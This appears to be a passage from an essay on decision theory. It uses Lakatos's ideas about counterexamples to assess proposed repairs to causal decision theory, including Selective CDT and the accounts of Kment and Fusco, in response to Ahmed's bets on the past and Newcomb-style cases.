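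Adding up earnings over many cases brings back the problem of choosing the cases, and differences in prize size make it worse. In a single game against a 99% accurate predictor, a one-boxer earns $979,000 more on average than a two-boxer. That would make up for 979,000 other decisions in which her theory cost her a dollar each time.

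## How can one tell a repair from an exception made for one case?

In the two rooms, UDT 1.1 gives the same payoffs as UDT 1.0 with a special clause for that case. To tell which is the better revision, we have to look at other cases and at the reason for the change. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied the same problem for mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), which follows the history of a theorem about solid shapes.

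### Lakatos on counterexamples

Leonhard Euler noticed that the number of a polyhedron's vertices, minus its edges, plus its faces, always seems to equal 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

Mathematicians can exclude the hollow cube by insisting that it isn't really a polyhedron, which Lakatos calls "monster-barring". They can also restrict the claim to a class that looks safe, such as convex polyhedra, but that gives up L-shaped blocks, for which the formula is correct, and doesn't explain what went wrong. Lakatos prefers to look for the faulty assumption in the proof. The proof cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube because its inner and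 outer surfaces are separate. Restricting the theorem to polyhedra that can be flattened this way keeps the L-shaped blocks and excludes the hollow cube because the proof fails for it. It also excludes picture frames, which give 0, even if nobody has thought of them yet.

Lakatos later applied a similar idea to science. He called a series of theories *progressive* if each new version predicts something its predecessor didn't, and at least some of these predictions turn out to be right. A series is *degenerating* if each new version only accounts for facts that people already knew. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers inferred that another planet existed and then found Neptune. They would have learned nothing by adding "except for Uranus" to the law of gravity. In decision theory, the nearest thing to a new prediction is a verdict in a case that the theory's author didn't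 have in mind.

The comparison with mathematics has limits. Anyone who counts the vertices, edges and faces of the hollow cube finds that V − E + F is 4, but people disagree about whether Mary should shoot, so a causal theorist can deny that her case is a counterexample. It is harder to find the fault in a motivating idea like Wedgwood's than in a proof like Cauchy's. Restricting a claim is also a more serious loss in decision theory. A theorem about only convex polyhedra is still a good theorem, but a decision theory that excludes some situations gives no guidance to people who face them and still have to choose.

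### A procedure for judging a revision

The following procedure combines Lakatos's question about the faulty assumption with checks that critics have used on particular theories.

1. Work out the revision's verdict in the case that prompted it. Every author does this, though not always with numbers.
2. Vary the payoffs, the number of options and the agent's credences. Schwarz raised a payoff in the psychopath button case, Gupta and Briggs added options, and Joyce changed Mary's credences.
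3. Rerun every earlier case, including those that the old theory got right. Sobel's popcorn problem, for instance, also counts against lexical ratificationism.
4. Check that the rule always gives an answer. Jeffrey's ratifiability rule doesn't, and Skalse assumes that any satisfactory theory does.
5. List the principles that the revision breaks. Briggs and Podgorski do this with proofs, which also cover cases that nobody has described.
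6. Ask whether the change follows from a diagnosis of the fault or only describes the case. This question comes from Lakatos, and Weatherson's distrust of complicated, disjunctive theories points the same way.

Briggs's proof means that almost every revision will break some attractive principle. The list is still useful because it forces the author to say which principle she is giving up and why.

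Lexical ratificationism gives the verdict that Egan wanted about Mary and always permits something, but it fails in the popcorn problem and in Gupta's case. The rule looks even worse if the typical non-smoker in Gupta's case gets −1 instead of 1 for giving up. No option is then ratifiable, so the man follows EDT, smokes and gets about 5. He does better because one of his options got worse. The rule also lacks a diagnosis, since nothing explains why EDT should be right when no option is ratifiable.

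Benchmark theory has a diagnosis, Gandalf's principle, but Mary's pill showed that the theory's formula doesn't implement that principle. Wedgwood's rule for leaving out dominated options is a form of monster-barring, since it excludes the pill without fixing the fault in the formula. The theory always gives an answer, but it gets the popcorn problem wrong and breaks both of Briggs's conditions.

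UDT 1.1 does better. Dai traced the problem to choosing an output for one input at a time, and choosing a whole mapping from inputs to outputs removes that problem wherever there are several inputs. The agent also takes the $20 in the coin case and still pays Omega. The rule may not always give an answer, because its verdicts about Susan and Mary depend on M, which nobody has fully specified. But UDT 1.0 had the same gap, so this counts against the theory rather than the repair.

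### Ahmed's bets on the past

A more recent counterexample to CDT is a good case for a full test because several philosophers have tried to repair the theory in response to it. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed describes an agent, Alice, who must take one of two bets on a proposition P. P is true if and only if the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
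| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Suppose that Alice is certain of determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Since she can't influence the past, CDT uses the same credence *p* in P for both bets:

U(Bet 1) = 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

U(Bet 2) = *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead of Bet 2 whatever *p* is. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore assigns −1 to Bet 1 and 1 to Bet 2, and recommends Bet 2. Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

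A causal theorist could defend Bet 1 as she defends two-boxing, by pointing out that people who take Bet 2 would have won $10 with Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, call people who say this "die-hard causalists" and answer that Alice could win $10 only by breaking the laws of nature, so betting in the hope of winning it is wishful. Newcomb's problem is different if the predictor is only 99% accurate, because some two-boxers leave with $1,001,000.

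The older revisions don't help Alice. Only Bet 1 is ratifiable, so lexical ratificationism recommends it. Kment says in a footnote that benchmark theory gets Ahmed's cases right, but its formula, given earlier, scores Bet 1 at 4.5 and Bet 2 at −4.5 if the states are P and not-P.

Ahmed also has a case about the laws. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, calls the two cases together a powerful challenge to CDT, which he usually defends. Suppose Alice is 90% confident in L, a deterministic system of laws. She can assert L or deny it, and she gets 1 if what she says is true and 0 if it is false. Surely she should assert L.

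To apply CDT, we need to know what would have been true if she had spoken differently. On Lewis's account of such conditionals, the past would have been the same until just before her choice, and then a small violation of the actual laws would have let her act differently. So if L is true and Alice asserts it, then L would have been false if she had denied it. This gives the following payoffs, provided that L, if false, would have been false whatever she said:

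| | L is true and she asserts it | L is true and she denies it | L is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assert L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deny L | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Denying L is never worse and is sometimes better. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) point out in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that under CDT people should therefore deny Newtonian physics no matter how confident they are that it is true.

One might blame Lewis's account of conditionals for this. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* explains that, under determinism, the present could have been different only if either the laws or the distant past had been different too. If we say that the past would have been different, CDT gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases. But Kment then rewrites P to be about what the actual past would lead Alice to do under whatever laws hold. Her choice now makes no difference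 to P on the new account either, so CDT recommends Bet 1 again.

### Denying that Alice has a choice

Joyce defended CDT in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book by arguing that Alice isn't making a real decision, because whatever she does, she could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better. He doesn't think determinism abolishes choice in general. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can ignore what the laws determine because her payoffs depend only on the weather, but Alice can't because her payoffs depend on what the past determines.

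This excludes the awkward case, much as some mathematicians excluded the hollow cube. Sandgren and Williamson doubt that caring about a deterministic hypothesis could turn a choice into something else, and they vary the example to show what goes wrong. In their version there are three options, and each state rules out exactly one of them:

| | P (rules out A) | Q (rules out B) | R (rules out C) |
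| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Option C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two options remain in every state, so even Joyce should agree that the agent has a choice. If the agent thinks the states equally likely, CDT scores A at about 33 and the others at about 7. But A is worth something only in the state where the agent can't take it, so everyone who takes A gets nothing. Anyone who sets aside only cases where the agent has no alternative still has to deal with this one.

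Kment's objection concerns an agent who isn't certain of determinism. In a variant of Ahmed's case, Joyce sets aside the possibility that determinism is true and evaluates the options on the assumption that it is false. Kment describes someone who is highly confident of determinism and can bet on it or against it:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
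| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

If she ignores the left-hand column, she should bet against determinism for the sake of $1. Few people would accept that advice, and changing only the payoffs was enough to produce it.

### Removing outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson accept the case and look for the fault in CDT's calculation. They think CDT is right to consider what would happen if the agent acted in various ways, but that some of those conditionals are irrelevant to her choice. For example, "If Alice took Bet 1, she would win $10" may be true when P is true, but it gives her no reason to take Bet 1, because she knows that winning would require different laws.

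Their theory, Selective CDT, has three steps. The agent first removes each combination of an option and a state that she knows would violate the laws. For each option, she then spreads her credence over the remaining states in proportion to her original credences. Finally, she calculates expected utility with these new credences. For Alice, only not-P remains under Bet 1 and only P remains under Bet 2. Bet 1 scores −1 and Bet 2 scores 1, so she takes Bet 2. In the case with three options, A scores 0 and the others score 10.

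EDT gives the same scores, so one could suspect Sandgren and Williamson of using EDT under another name wherever CDT does badly. They reply that they remove an outcome because it is futile to aim at it, not because taking the bet is evidence against it. When the predictor is an ordinary fallible one, there is no outcome to remove, so Selective CDT recommends taking both boxes. Their reply seems fair, because their reason for removing outcomes would make sense to someone who had never heard of Ahmed's bets.

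The theory does less well if Alice is only 99% confident that the past determines her choice. Sandgren and Williamson consider removing an outcome only when the agent is certain that it would break the laws, when her confidence that it would passes a threshold, or when she knows that it would. If they require certainty, the theory again recommends Bet 1. If they use a threshold, a tiny change in confidence can reverse the advice. They don't choose between these versions, and say they have no firm intuitions about the case.

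Kment adds a coin that was tossed yesterday and had a 60% chance of landing tails. P is now the proposition that the past determines that Alice takes Bet B. Bet A pays $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads. Bet B pays $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. If Alice takes Bet A, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she takes Bet B, P is true, so she wins if it landed tails, a 60% chance. But CDT recommends Bet A, because its expected value in dollars is 0.4 + 0.6*p* and Bet B's is only 0.6*p*, where *p* is the probability Alice assigns to P.

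On Kment's reading, Selective CDT does the same, because Alice could win or lose either bet without breaking any laws, so there is no outcome to remove. The theory would give the right scores, 0.4 and 0.6, if its states specified both P and the result of the toss. But Sandgren and Williamson describe states only by what each option would pay.

Selective CDT also gets the bet on L wrong, as its proponents acknowledge. They proposed separate changes for that case, including a new account of conditionals and a requirement that excludes the bet from decision theory. They also wanted to preserve two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that Selective CDT does this. It seems to fail in at least one version. If the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction, the only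 outcomes left are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

### Assuming that each option is possible

Kment thinks the problem comes from the idea that agents should choose the act with the best effects. Suppose pressing a button would improve the world, but if you don't press it, a stranger will later press another button with the same result. Pressing yours would *cause* the improvement, but you have no reason to press it. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* uses cases like this and cases involving determinism to distinguish what an act would cause from what would happen if the agent performed it.

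Kment's replacement holds fixed all the facts that the agent's decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. Because those facts sometimes make an option impossible, he evaluates each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. If the past and the laws allow Alice to take Bet 1, then P is false and she loses $1. If they allow her to take Bet 2, then P is true and she wins $1.

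In effect, the agent uses EDT to the extent that she thinks such facts determine her choice, and CDT to the extent that she thinks they don't. If *w* is the probability that her choice is determined, on the assumption that option A is possible, then:

U(A) = *w* × (EDT's score for A, if her choice is determined) + (1 − *w*) × (CDT's score for A, if it isn't)

The same rule gives the right answers in the coin case and in the ordinary version of the bet on L. It doesn't need a threshold, because uncertainty about determinism only changes the weights. If Alice is 99% confident that the past determines her choice, and otherwise evenly undecided, she still takes Bet 2. One diagnosis covers cases for which Sandgren and Williamson need several changes, which counts in its favour in Lakatos's terms.

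Changing the credences produces a stranger result. Kment describes an agent who considers three possibilities:

| Credence | Is L true? | What the past and the laws determine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Yes | She denies L |
| 10% | Yes | She asserts L |
| 30% | No | Neither, but she has a 1/7 chance of asserting L |

Asserting L is possible only in the last two rows, where L has a probability of 10/40, or 1/4. Denying L is possible only in the top and bottom rows, where L is false with probability 30/90, or 1/3. So Kment's rule recommends denying L, although the agent is 70% confident that it is true. On these figures, people who assert L are right 70% of the time, compared with 30% for people who deny it. Kment finds this recommendation plausible on reflection, but it looks a lot like the advice for which CDT was criticized.

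Kment's rule also changes the advice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not the agent's choice is determined. Let *d* be her credence that it is determined, and let her be equally likely to take one box or both. Then *w* is (*d*/2)/(1 − *d*/2) for each option, and:

U(one box) = 990,000*w* + 500,000 × (1 − *w*)

U(both boxes) = 11,000*w* + 501,000 × (1 − *w*)

One-boxing scores higher when *w* is above 1/980, which happens when *d* is above about 0.2%. An agent who wants to keep taking both boxes must therefore be almost certain that nothing outside her influence determines her choice, and most two-boxers probably didn't think their view depended on this certainty.

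Critics also object to a jump in the scores. If the agent is certain that the past gives one of her options a 99.99% chance without determining it, Kment's rule scores the options at 500,000 and 501,000. If she becomes certain that the past determines her choice, the scores become 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that her credence in the million, assuming that one-boxing is possible, jumps at the same point. This explains the jump, but it won't reassure someone who thinks the last hundredth of a percent shouldn't matter so much.

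Kment accepts that his rule conflicts with the usual dominance argument for two-boxing. Bet 1 dominates Bet 2, so anyone who thinks Alice should take Bet 2 has to restrict the dominance principle. Kment restricts it to cases where assuming either option to be possible doesn't change the probabilities of the states.

### Letting Alice's credences shift

Elga (2022) turned Ahmed's challenge into a general proof in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Alice again thinks that L is probably true, and she can raise her hand or keep it down. In one problem, she wins a prize if she raises it and L is true, or if she keeps it down and L is false. Elga thinks she should raise it. The other problem is a version of Newcomb's. Let H be the proposition that the past was such that, under L, Alice raises her hand. She gets a million if H is true, whatever she does, and an extra thousand if she keeps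 her hand down, so a two-boxer keeps it down.

Elga shows that no theory can give both of these answers if it works by supposing each option in turn and adjusting a single set of credences. If L is true and Alice raises her hand, H must be true. If H is true and she keeps it down, L must be false. And if raising her hand is the better bet on L, then L must be more probable on the supposition that she raises it than not-L is on the supposition that she doesn't. Putting these together:

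P(H, if she raises it) ≥ P(L, if she raises it) > P(not-L, if she doesn't) ≥ P(H, if she doesn't)

So the million is more probable supposing she raises her hand. If the extra payment is small enough compared with the million, she should raise her hand in the Newcomb problem too.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) answers that Alice may start with the same credences in both problems without ending with the same ones. The prizes affect what she expects to do, and this is evidence about what the past determines. In Fusco's example, a woman can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to leave. If she is 75% confident that she will stay, the expected value under CDT is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for leaving. But if she sets off anyway, she becomes confident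 that the money is in Secaucus, and leaving then looks better. On Fusco's view, she may do either.

In the same way, when Alice is betting on L, she can become confident that she will raise her hand, and when she faces the Newcomb problem, she can become confident that she will keep it down. Elga's proof doesn't apply directly, because it concerns one set of credences and she ends up with two.

It isn't clear that this removes the conflict. Suppose Alice is 90% confident in L and nearly sure that she will raise her hand to bet on it. She must then be about 90% confident in H. To check her decision, she has to suppose that she keeps her hand down. On that supposition, L and H can't both stay at 90%, because they would then be true together with a probability of at least 80%, and together they guarantee that she raises her hand. If she keeps L, raising her hand is the better bet. If she keeps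 H, L is probably false on this supposition, and keeping her hand down does at least as well. But two-boxing in the Newcomb problem depends on keeping H. Fusco says that her approach doesn't require an answer about whether the laws or the past would have been different, yet Alice can't compare her options without one.

Shifting credences also don't help with Ahmed's original bets, where Bet 1 is $9 ahead whatever Alice expects to do. Fusco favours the rule of choosing a ratifiable option if possible, using causal utilities, but this rule brings back the trouble in the earlier cases. Mary has no ratifiable option, and the rule requires Gupta's man to give up smoking and allows the woman in the cinema to go to a counter that is probably empty.

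### Should one revision deal with every case?

The table compares the proposals. It shows selective CDT without its authors' separate changes for bets on the laws, and it uses Mary's original credences.

| | Selective CDT | Kment | Fusco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's original bets | Bet 2 | Bet 2 | Bet 1 |
| Bets with the coin | Bet A | Bet B | Bet A |
| Bet on L | deny L | assert L | may assert L, if the laws stay fixed |
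| Newcomb's problem, choice not determined | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes |
| Newcomb's problem, laws guarantee the prediction | one box | one box | two boxes |
| Murder lesion, choice not determined | shoot | shoot | no ratifiable option |

Kment says that Egan's cases and several others reveal different faults in CDT, and he doesn't claim that his account can handle them. Under his rule, Mary should sometimes refrain. Shooting scores +2 if her choice isn't determined and −22 if it is. With her initial credence of 1/7 that she will shoot, she should refrain if she is more than about 39% confident that her choice is determined. But people who think Mary should refrain don't first ask what she thinks about determinism. This supports Kment's claim that her case has a different source, and the verdict shouldn't count as a success for his rule.

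So it seems good practice for him to leave Egan's cases aside. If two counterexamples expose different faults, a single change that gets both right may do so by accident, and an author who insists on covering both may end up adding a separate clause for each. A narrow revision is more suspicious when it handles only some of the cases that seem to expose the same fault. In both of Ahmed's cases, Alice has to consider acting in a way that the past and the laws may rule out, so it counts against Selective CDT that it handles only one of them without further changes.

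Narrow revisions do leave work for later. Someone who added Joyce's rule about deliberation to Kment's account to handle Mary's case would have to repeat every check on the combined account. As Mary deliberates, her credence that she will shoot changes. This changes the probability that her choice is determined, on the assumption that shooting is possible, and therefore the weight Kment's formula gives to EDT.
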